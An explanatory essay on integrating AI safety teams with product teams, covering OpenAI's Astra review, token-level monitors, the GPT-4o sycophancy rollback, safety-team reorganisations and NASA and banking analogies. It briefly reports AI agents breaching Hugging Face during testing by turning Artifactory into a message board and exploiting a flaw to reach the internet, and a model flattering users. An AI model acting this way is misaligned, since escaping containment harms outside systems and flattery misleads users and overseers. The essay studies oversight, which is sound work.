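# Integrating AI safety teams with product and deployment teams

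## What safety teams and product teams do, and where their work meets

At companies that develop large artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a *safety team* finds, measures and reduces the harm a model could do. It studies alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), builds safeguards against misuse and tests for dangerous abilities. A *product team* turns the model into a service, releases it and runs it. Both teams depend on the researchers who train the model.

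The two teams need each other's work, but they can want different things. A late safety finding can delay a launch that the product team has prepared for months, and a premature launch can expose millions of people to a faulty model. Some people would connect the teams by placing safety staff inside product teams. Others want a safety team that reports to its own head, or two distinct teams with strong links between them.

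### One model from training to release

OpenAI described the development of one model, Astra, in a series of posts in August and September 2026. The posts are the company's own account and cover procedures more than disagreements, but they show where the work of the safety and product teams meets.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what the model can reach. Employees then use the model for practical work, and then the company releases it to customers. The model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision to move it, and a committee of the board may oversee that decision.

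The teams start working together as early as training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and tightened its controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new routine. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word fragment) and pass suspicious cases to slower and more expensive automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

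One team probably could not settle such an alarm alone, because researchers know what the training run was supposed to do, while safety staff know how to recognize a model that is working around its limits. The arrangement also burdens the researchers. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing power used to run a model) that it monitors, and says that the wider security work has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

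Risk evaluation comes next, though in practice it overlaps with training. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on an existing benchmark, but staff worried that the problems had appeared in its training, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system. Based on this work, OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level.

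The published benchmark results are for Astra with the access that OpenAI grants for defensive security work, while ordinary customers get a more restricted configuration. A safety team cannot say how dangerous a release is until it knows what customers will receive, and much of that is a product decision.

Deciding how strict safeguards should be also takes input from both teams. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A second safeguard monitors the model's reasoning and actions and stops work that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action, while for software that calls the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Safety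 staff can estimate which attacks a less sensitive monitor would let through, and product staff can estimate how many customers a more sensitive one would drive away.

### The launch decision and its aftermath

In a *launch decision*, someone with authority decides whether a model or feature ships, waits or changes. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company does not deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, staff record why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety team can build most of this argument alone, but it needs the product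 team to describe the context.

Other companies send hard cases to different bodies. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind has internal councils for safety and responsibility.

OpenAI chose to release Astra widely but keep its most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI wrote little in its posts about the arguments inside the company. An earlier, smaller launch is more informative about those.

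In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch. The new version did well in automated tests of behaviour, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results. But some of the expert testers who had used the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and decided to launch the update.

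It finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began fully restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

Two things went wrong here, and they call for different remedies. Research on emotional reliance had not reached the people who designed the launch tests, and closer contact between teams might have fixed that. The decision-makers did hear the testers' doubts but gave them too little weight. It is not obvious that more contact would have helped with this second problem, but a rule might have, and OpenAI afterwards promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. OpenAI describes the testers as experienced model designers, however, so this was not simply a dispute between safety and product teams.

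After release, the flow of information reverses. OpenAI's governance framework lists automated monitoring, reports from employees, support tickets, regulators and the press among the ways the company may learn of an incident. The people who run a service will often see the first signs, and they know how to change it without breaking it. But it takes the safety team's knowledge to judge whether fifty strange complaints point to one dangerous fault.

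### What each side knows and what its employer rewards

Interviews in industry also suggest that knowledge is split between roles. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 23 practitioners from 17 companies about their work on fairness. Participants described technical colleagues who judged a model by its outputs and gave little thought to how customers would experience it. Designers and product managers understood customers' concerns but often could not turn them into tests. The sample is small and fairness is only one kind of harm, but safety and product teams plausibly face the same gap, since the safety team knows how models fail and how attackers behave, while the product team knows who uses the service, what they use it for, and what they will tolerate.

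Safety work is harder to reward than product work because its results are harder to document. A product team can point to a launch and the customers it brought in, while a safety team's best result is often an accident that was prevented. In the 2023 interviews by Deng and colleagues, participants said that most of their employers left fairness work out of annual staff evaluations, so a few motivated people did it on top of their ordinary jobs.

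Commercial pressure adds to this. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public while their safety choices threatened to put them on different release schedules. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that its internal culture puts growth and rapid development before safety. No court has yet tested the allegation. Product leaders do not always push for speed. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's head of product management called a June release "deliberately more conservative".

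### Three arrangements and three ways to bond teams

*Embedding* means placing safety staff in a product or research team, where they work daily and often report to that team's manager. For example, a safety engineer might join the group that builds a coding assistant, attend its planning meetings and test each feature as colleagues write it.

An *independent safety function* is a safety team whose budget, promotions and reporting line do not depend on the people whose work it judges. Its head might report to a board committee and send that committee a written recommendation before every major launch.

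*Distinct but linked* teams keep their own managers, goals and working habits, and the company works to connect them. The connections would typically be a named contact on each side, a weekly meeting and a launch checklist that both teams must sign. Organisation theorists use *differentiation* for how far teams differ and *integration* for how well they collaborate.

Companies mix these forms, and outsiders cannot always tell which form a company has. For example, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A company can also decide where people work separately from whom they report to. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to unreleased models, source code and conversations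 with its engineers. Their assessors work close to the research teams but are employed by their own organisations.

Whatever the arrangement, a company can try to strengthen the relationship between the teams in several ways. In a *joint exercise*, both teams practise decisions they would have to make together. They might rehearse a false alarm at two in the morning, with 30 minutes to decide whether to stop a training run, and then hold a *debrief* on what happened and why. In a *role exchange*, a member of one team temporarily does the other team's work. For example, a product manager might spend three months writing risk evaluations.

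*Shared work* is a real task that both teams are responsible for. One product manager in the 2023 interviews turned some of the team's regular progress meetings into "co-evaluation meetings", where the whole team examined how often the model raised false alarms or missed real cases in its actual uses. For each step in building the model, the product side set a fairness requirement and the engineers supplied a guideline for meeting it. Other participants organised design workshops and company-wide hackathons, though one found that colleagues expected a single workshop to settle the matter permanently.

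### What researchers know about AI companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies. "Responsible AI" is a broad label for fairness, transparency, privacy, security and safety. The reviewers searched for peer-reviewed work from 2018 to August 2025 that drew on people in industry, and more than half of what they found dates from 2023 or 2024.

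Researchers used interviews in 106 of the reviewed studies, surveys in 28 and workshops in 26, with some studies using several methods. Three studies used contextual inquiry, which means questioning people while they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. A few of the review's other statistics are inconsistent, so the method counts are safer to use. For example, the share of studies with participants from the United States is around 80% in one place and 38% in another.

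More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described understaffed teams and evaluations squeezed into timetables set by model developers or feature teams. Leaders often resisted the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Startups had more trouble than large companies. Some people feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking. Since 2023, however, studies have reported more dedicated roles and more routine procedures, and some employers now count documentation towards performance targets.

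Deng and colleagues also found friction between functions, much of it because people had trouble communicating across fields. Engineers and data scientists struggled to explain audit results to designers, managers and compliance staff, while people with a background in law, ethics or design had difficulty turning principles into instructions an engineer could follow. Generative AI has made this worse, because designers and policy staff find these systems harder to understand than older ones.

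A complaint reported in 120 studies is common, but the count doesn't show how much harm it does or what would fix it. People who agree to talk about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The research concentrates on engineers, responsible-AI specialists and user researchers, so it mostly records one side of the relationship, and the reviewers ask for more work on product managers and executives. They recommend building responsible-AI checks into ordinary product reviews and launch gates, and giving named people clear responsibility and a way to escalate problems. Both are sensible, but two experiments cannot show which does more good.

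Also, most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning. The reviewers say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI, and they name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies researchers should study next.

### Borrowing evidence from other fields

A proper test of the three arrangements would assign them at random to many similar teams and count the harms that followed. Such a test would be hard to run at AI companies. Only a handful build the most capable models, and they restrict access to their staff. They also reorganise at the same time as they change models and leaders, and severe accidents are too rare to compare. Most of the controlled evidence on exercises, exchanges and team structure comes from organisations such as armies and hospitals, because they have many comparable teams that repeat similar tasks, and researchers there can often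 measure results.

How far a borrowed finding transfers depends on things a reader can check:

- **Whether the people studied wanted the same outcome.** A surgeon and a nurse both want the patient to recover. A safety team may have to stop something that the product team badly wants to ship, so a method that improves coordination in an operating theatre may do little for a dispute over a launch.
- **Whether the task repeats, and how soon people learn if they were right.** Drills suit familiar emergencies. A new model may fail in a way that nobody has rehearsed, and the harm may take months to appear.
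- **What the researchers measured.** Trust and satisfaction are weak evidence if the aim is to catch dangerous faults. They can even mislead, because a reviewer who grows close to colleagues may start to see things their way, a drift known as *capture*.
- **How strong the comparison was.** A study with a control group, many teams and a follow-up some months later deserves more weight than a survey on the last day of a course.

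The same finding can therefore transfer well to one part of the release workflow and badly to another. The 30-minute alarm during training looks much like an emergency in a hospital or on a ship, because the teams share a goal, time is short and the steps are mostly known in advance. The GPT-4o launch had few of these features. Nobody faced an emergency, the measurements favored release, and the people with doubts had only an impression as evidence against it.

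## The case for putting safety staff inside product and research teams

The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off raised their doubts when it was nearly ready to ship. People who favour embedding want safety staff involved much earlier, while a model or product is still easy to change.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made this argument in July 2026, when the company put its safety and research teams under one executive. Wired saw his memo to staff, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes it. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, so "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

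### Why an early start might help

Suppose a company is building an assistant that reads a customer's email and acts on it. At the first planning meeting, a safety engineer points out that a stranger could hide instructions in a message and the assistant might follow them. The team can decide then that the assistant will ask the customer before it sends or deletes anything. If the engineer first sees the assistant a week before launch, following the same advice would mean rebuilding a finished product that the sales staff have already promised to customers. Managers may then look for reasons to believe the attack is unlikely.

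A reviewer who comes in late also has fewer choices, because colleagues have already picked the training data, decided which tools the model can use and announced a date. The reviewer can approve the launch, delay it or ask for a filter to be added. Faster releases make this worse, since a two-week review takes up a small part of a six-month release cycle but half of a four-week one. A company that wants to keep its four-week cycle will have to shorten the review or start it sooner.

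Working apart from engineers can also harm a reviewer's judgement. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) offers five explanations of why companies that publish ethical principles for AI often fail to put them into practice. One is that companies separate the engineers who build a system from the managers and compliance staff who think about its wider effects. The paper argues that someone outside the engineering team may ban a system that engineers could have modified, or recommend one without fully understanding its risks. If this is right, embedding safety staff should prevent some needless delays as well as some harmful launches. Engineers would also hear how their colleagues weigh profit against effects on society, and could use that in their designs.

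Schiff and colleagues therefore recommend integrated teams. An AI development team might include ethnographers, policy scholars or philosophers, who would assess the system's impact alongside the engineers building it. Some organisations had proposed adding a resident "ethics engineer". Schiff and colleagues urge companies to go further by having technical and non-technical staff learn each other's languages and work together.

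The paper argues for this but does not test it. Its case study, on AI for restoring forests, illustrates how a team might assess a system's impact but does not compare integrated teams with separate ones. The paper also focuses mainly on the gap between technical and non-technical staff, whereas many safety researchers at AI companies are engineers or scientists. But it adds that even technical experts may struggle to suggest improvements to a system they did not help create, and this probably applies to AI companies. For example, an alignment researcher can read the training code and still not know why a colleague chose a particular dataset.

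Supporters of embedding also hope that it will stop builders from leaving safety to somebody else. Schiff and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which engineers expect managers or liability officers to deal with the wider harms, while the ethicists hired for the purpose may only be able to advise. In an integrated team, the engineer who built the email assistant would also help to attack it, would have to repair whatever failed, and would quickly learn whether the repair worked. Chen made a similar point about research in general when he told the Financial Times, according to Dataconomy, that combining research with real-world deployment helps by "speeding up feedback, learning cycles, and rigor". He was defending OpenAI's research strategy, not its handling of safety.

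Involving safety staff early works best for dangers that people can foresee. Staff had to test Astra itself to learn whether it would reach the Critical level of cybersecurity ability, because no planning meeting could have established that. A company that does this will still need to examine the finished model.

The attack on Hugging Face gives the argument some support because it happened during testing, so a review just before launch would have come too late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had turned Artifactory, a tool for storing software, into an improvised message board, and later used an unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A safety specialist working beside the researchers might have recognised those signals,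 although this is a guess. The attack came within days of the July merger, so the weeks of missed warnings are weak evidence of how well the merged organisation works.

### Whether safety can be everyone's job

Elon Musk has defended a much stronger claim, that a company needs no safety department. In early 2026, after the safety team at his company xAI had left, he answered critics by saying that "everyone's job is safety" there. He also dismissed safety teams as powerless and fake, a way to reassure outsiders. The blogger thezvi, who is openly critical of Musk, reports this in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, quoting the phrase about everyone's job but paraphrasing the rest.

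Musk has a point about powerless teams, since a company can hire a few respected researchers, mention them in press releases and ignore their recommendations. But making everyone responsible for safety does not fix this. Somebody has to build the test for biological risks, which takes months of work and uncommon knowledge. If the job belongs to all the engineers equally, each of them can reasonably assume that a colleague is doing it. Schiff and colleagues want companies to answer the many hands problem with "a concrete division of labor", so their case for integrated teams is also a case against Musk's version. Embedding moves specialists into other teams, so a company still has to employ them.

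One former xAI employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Devin Kim, an engineer, is suing xAI. He says he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about Grok, the company's chatbot, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders (Bloomberg Government, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). If his account is true, xAI fired him for treating safety as part of his job.

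These claims come from unhappy former staff, and a company whose owner disliked restrictions might have neglected safety under any structure. xAI also had a founder, Jimmy Ba, in charge of both research and safety until February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Musk himself seems to see some use in reviewers who did not build the model. Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* (2026) reports his proposal that leading AI companies talk every few weeks about safety and security, and that someone, preferably not the government, review the most advanced models before release.

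### OpenAI's reorganisations, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has rearranged its safety teams repeatedly, which makes its history an obvious place to look for evidence about embedding.

OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. By December the company had given up looking for a successor and was replacing his division with three teams, according to a report in The Information summarised in TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely, Superalignment on aligning AI more intelligent than humans, and Preparedness on assessing the risks of the company's general-purpose models.

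OpenAI's Superalignment team closed within six months. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's compute, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* recounts that both men left in May 2024, Leike with a public complaint about the company's priorities, and that OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had failed to provide the promised compute. This counts against the idea that closeness to research brings influence, since the team went without that compute even though one of its leaders was the company's most senior scientist.

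Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that later in 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who had set up Preparedness, to a different role in its research organisation. In October Miles Brundage resigned as head of AGI Readiness, and OpenAI disbanded his team and absorbed it into others. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* quotes his view that neither the world nor any leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

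In 2025, OpenAI instead centralized authority. A spokesperson told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, that the company had recently consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Candela, the new head of Preparedness, stepped down that April to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team.

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a team it had created in September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the seven employees had moved to other teams and that their leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the moves to TechCrunch. Platformer describes a group that promoted the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, but OpenAI's own description, quoted in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026), was about keeping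 AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". TNW calls the team Superalignment's successor. If Platformer's description is the most accurate, the closure had little to do with technical safety work.

The reporting lines are clearest for the July 2026 merger. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Mia Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety, and the safety teams now report to her. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. This is a mild form of embedding, since Chen announced a change in the management above the safety staff, who kept their own teams and head.

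Nobody seems to dispute those facts, but people can read the motive in different ways. Gizmodo suggests that the industry is immature and still finding out where safety checks belong in the process. It also offers a less generous reading, that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to ship products faster, but says there is no direct evidence for this.

OpenAI disputes the last change. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and given responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. As of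 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, now works on the implications of AI that improves itself.

Both sides agree that different people are now responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether specialists who share a boss are still a team. This matters in practice because when a model is slightly worrying in both biology and cybersecurity, someone needs to put the two findings together. OpenAI did not explain in its statement how this happens below Jain's level.

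### Why this history cannot settle the question

OpenAI changed too many things at once for anyone to isolate the effect of embedding. Within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, it lost Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Earlier reorganisations came with departures too. Fortune (August 2024) described an exodus of researchers working on AGI safety, and OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. If OpenAI's safety work declined after a reorganisation, the loss of experienced people might explain it just as well as the new reporting lines.

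A comparison of the months before and after the merger would also mix its effect with that of faster releases. Chen gave shorter release cycles as a reason for the merger, so safety staff had less time per model in the same period that they moved closer to research. The comparison could also make the new structure look worse than it was because the models were becoming more dangerous, or better than it was because OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face attack.

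Counting incidents would not solve this problem, since safety staff who work beside researchers may report more incidents simply because they see more of what goes on. It is also unclear how much organizational structure was to blame for the Hugging Face attack, because Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing.

Astra's delay in August is similarly hard to interpret. It could be evidence for the new arrangement, since OpenAI slowed a dangerous model only weeks after it had supposedly broken up the team for judging such models. But TNW notes that OpenAI has not said who made the decision. Whoever made it may have been using methods and habits learned in the old Preparedness team, in which case the team's benefits could fade slowly.

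A company could gather better evidence than this. For each safety concern, it could record when someone first raised it, how far along the work was and whether anything changed as a result. It could also place safety engineers in some product teams several months before others and compare the two groups. This comparison would suit ordinary features, which large companies ship constantly, but it would provide less evidence about their most capable models, because they release only a few of those a year.

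### Early influence against a late veto

Critics of the July merger say that a safety team inside research has less independence, and so less power to delay or block a product, than a team that reports separately. Spreading the staff across product teams would weaken them further. Ten specialists in one team can compare findings, discover that three products share a fault and sign a single recommendation. If each joins a different product team, each sees only one product and argues alone with the people who set their workload. TNW makes a similar complaint about the reported break-up of Preparedness. Under the old structure, regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could point to a named team responsible for the judgement.

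Supporters of embedding argue that a safety team's strong collective voice does little good if executives hear it only at the end of a project. A central team can turn into a place where "warnings go to be filed rather than acted on", as TNW puts it, because the people writing the assessments are far from the models. An embedded safety engineer who talks her colleagues out of a risky feature in the first month does not have to block it in the sixth. Because blocking a launch is expensive and embarrassing, a team that depends on its veto will probably save it for the worst cases and let many moderate problems through.

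This reply is convincing for ordinary design faults, like the one in the email assistant. The engineers do not want strangers to control their product, and they mostly need someone to tell them about the fault in time. The reply is less convincing when the two sides disagree about whether to launch at all. An early adviser's influence depends partly on what may happen later if colleagues ignore her. A product manager has more reason to listen to her in the first month if somebody can still stop the launch in the sixth.

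Chen's argument also doesn't justify everything OpenAI did. He wanted safety staff to take part in decisions earlier, but they could attend planning meetings, read training plans and test early versions of the model while reporting to someone outside research, who would decide their pay and promotion. A shared boss does have advantages, because Glaese can order researchers to make time for a safety test and can settle disagreements quickly. But she is responsible for the progress of research as well as for safety, and if she settles a dispute quietly, the people above her may never learn about it.

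## The case for a safety team with its own line of command

A manager in Glaese's position can also influence the safety staff's pay and testing budget. Supporters of an independent safety team think this outweighs the advantages of a shared boss, because reviewers who depend on the people they review may soften their judgement even if nobody asks them to.

### How a reviewer bends without an order

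Suppose a safety engineer who works for the head of a product team is testing a coding assistant. In 3 of 200 trials, it deletes files the user told it to keep. Another thousand trials would show how serious this is, but they would take a week and the launch is in four days. Her manager asks whether she is sure and mentions that the sales staff have announced the date, but he doesn't tell her to drop the matter. She knows that he writes her annual review and that last year he praised a colleague for being pragmatic. She reports that the fault is rare and that the team should watch for it after launch.

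She may be right. But she would probably have asked for the extra week if her boss had no stake in the date.

The manager's control over the schedule limits how long a safety reviewer can spend on a review, and his control over the budget means that some tests never happen. His control over promotions has a slower effect. Reviewers who often object find that their careers stall, and some leave, while those whose judgement suits him stay and rise. As a result, after a few years his safety staff rarely disagree with him.

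This matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. If the assistant had deleted files in half the trials, the engineer would have reported it whoever paid her. Evidence about new AI models is often less clear. OpenAI, for example, could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

The argument for a separate line of command applies even when managers are honest. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, describes safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme for resources. Under that arrangement, the board wrote, "cost and schedule pressures can easily and unintentionally influence safety deliberations".

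A separate line of command would not remove every pressure on safety staff to approve a launch. Those who own shares in the company would still gain financially if the launch succeeded.

### How NASA got used to damage

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to keep hot gas inside a booster rocket. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

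The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first thought the Challenger disaster was a case of misconduct. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that, from the official report, "it looked like you had amoral, calculating managers". But when she read the documents in the National Archives, she found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedures. She called the problem the *normalization of deviance*. She later compared the Challenger and Columbia accidents in a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

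The shuttle's design allowed no erosion of the O-rings, but engineers found some after the second flight. They inspected the damage, calculated that the seal could tolerate more, and accepted the erosion. This became a precedent for later decisions. The evidence was confusing, because a flight with little or no erosion might follow one with erosion, which suggested that they had fixed the problem. They discounted some unusual cases because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage became common, they took its regularity as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA eventually lowered the problem's official risk rating, and every safe return seemed to confirm the decision.

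With Columbia, the process began even before the first shuttle flew. NASA expected some damage to the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat and budgeted for replacing them, so when foam from the external fuel tank began to hit the tiles, staff treated it as a maintenance problem. In January 2003, a piece of foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return.

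Exceptions had accumulated throughout the programme. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA was tracking 5,396 hazards, and 4,222 of these were failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of those. More than 36% of the waivers had gone ten years without a review.

Something similar could happen at an AI company that requires its models to refuse 95% of dangerous requests. One model scores 94%, so staff add a monitor and release it, and nothing bad happens. The next scores 92%, which looks close to 94%. By the fifth model, nobody may remember why the company chose 95%.

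Vaughan's account gives reason to doubt that an independent reviewer would have stopped NASA's slide. Her NASA chapter uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way an organisation's structure hides a problem's seriousness from people who could intervene. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority, and could not run their own tests to challenge the engineers' conclusions. An external safety panel was independent but inspected too rarely. Both heard about a problem only if the project engineers considered it serious. NASA also held a formal, adversarial review before each flight, open to everyone, and that review approved one flight after another.

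A reviewer who has a separate boss but reads the same reassuring reports as the engineers will probably reach the same conclusion. To do better, the reviewer needs raw data and the means to run new tests. A reviewer from outside the team has the advantage of not having approved the earlier exceptions, but this fades as the reviewer approves some too.

### The silent safety staff

During Columbia's 16-day flight, some engineers tried to get pictures of the damaged wing, but managers refused. The engineers assessing the strike then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that might have proved it. The board argued that in a sound safety culture, managers would have had to show that the shuttle was safe.

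Safety staff were present on the team studying the debris, in the room where engineers evaluated the mission, and in the mission managers' meetings, but the board found that they were "largely silent" throughout.

The shuttle programme's funding determined how much safety work it could "buy" from the safety organisations at NASA's centres, so it was paying the people who were supposed to check it. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters. He ran a safety review for headquarters before each launch while also advising the programme on safety, so he had to independently assess his own activities. The safety staff also lacked the means to do detailed analysis, so they could only approve the engineers' work or argue against people who almost always knew more.

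After the Challenger disaster, a presidential commission had already recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. The agency created an office at headquarters, but safety staff at its centres still depended for funding on the activities they oversaw. The government's General Accounting Office criticised this arrangement in 1990, and other reviewers complained about the lack of independence in 1999 and 2002.

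The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The authority would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could grant waivers. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct command of the shuttle's safety staff.

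Control over waivers is probably the most useful part for an AI company to copy. A veto at launch comes after staff have accepted many small exceptions, whereas a waiver authority has to consider each of them. A company could give one body the sole right to release a model that misses a safety threshold. That body would keep a list of every exception, with its reason and expiry date.

The evidence that this works comes from case studies. The board compared NASA with three organisations that had independent safety programmes:

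- **Naval Reactors**, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident.
- **SUBSAFE**, the Navy's programme to prevent submarines from flooding, did not let programme managers adjust safety requirements without outside approval.
- **The Aerospace Corporation** independently checked rockets for the US Air Force. Launches there failed at a rate of 2.9%, against 14.6% for commercial ones.

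These records are impressive, but the board chose the organisations because they had succeeded and did not look for independent safety bodies that had failed. Air Force launches may also differ from commercial ones in many ways besides the checking.

NASA's later record is also largely inconclusive. According to Sigma Pi Sigma's *Space is Hard*, the shuttle flew 22 times between 2005 and 2011 without a major incident. But NASA had also completed 24 launches without a failure before Challenger, under a safety system that the presidential commission later condemned.

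### Powerful risk officers at banks

Many banks can be compared, and they face a similar problem, because a trader can earn bonuses for years from a bet that seldom fails but loses a fortune when it does. *Stronger risk controls, lower risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) examines whether US bank holding companies (firms that own banks) took less of this kind of risk if they had strong, independent risk managers. It also considers whether risk managers might make no difference, because banks appoint them to satisfy regulators and leave the real power with the traders. This possibility is much like Musk's complaint about fake safety teams.

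They studied 72 listed companies that together held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007. From company filings for 1994 to 2009, they built a six-part index. Four parts covered the chief risk officer, who manages risk across the whole company: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether that person was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two covered the board's risk committee: whether any independent director on it had financial experience, and whether it met more often than average. They combined the six parts using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation among the companies.

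Their main measure of danger was *tail risk*, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Across the sample this was 4.7%.

In the August 2012 manuscript, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company's tail risk with its index a year earlier, adjusting for size, profits, bad loans and other differences. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk. When they compared each company with itself over time, the figure was 13.2%. On an average bad day, a company with an index one standard deviation higher would therefore see a fall of between 4.1% and 4.4%, instead of 4.7%.

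During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, companies that had scored well in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns. Their tail risk was 10.6% lower for each standard deviation increase in score. Companies with strong controls also seemed at first to own fewer risky mortgage securities, but this result was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the unusual holdings of the very largest companies.

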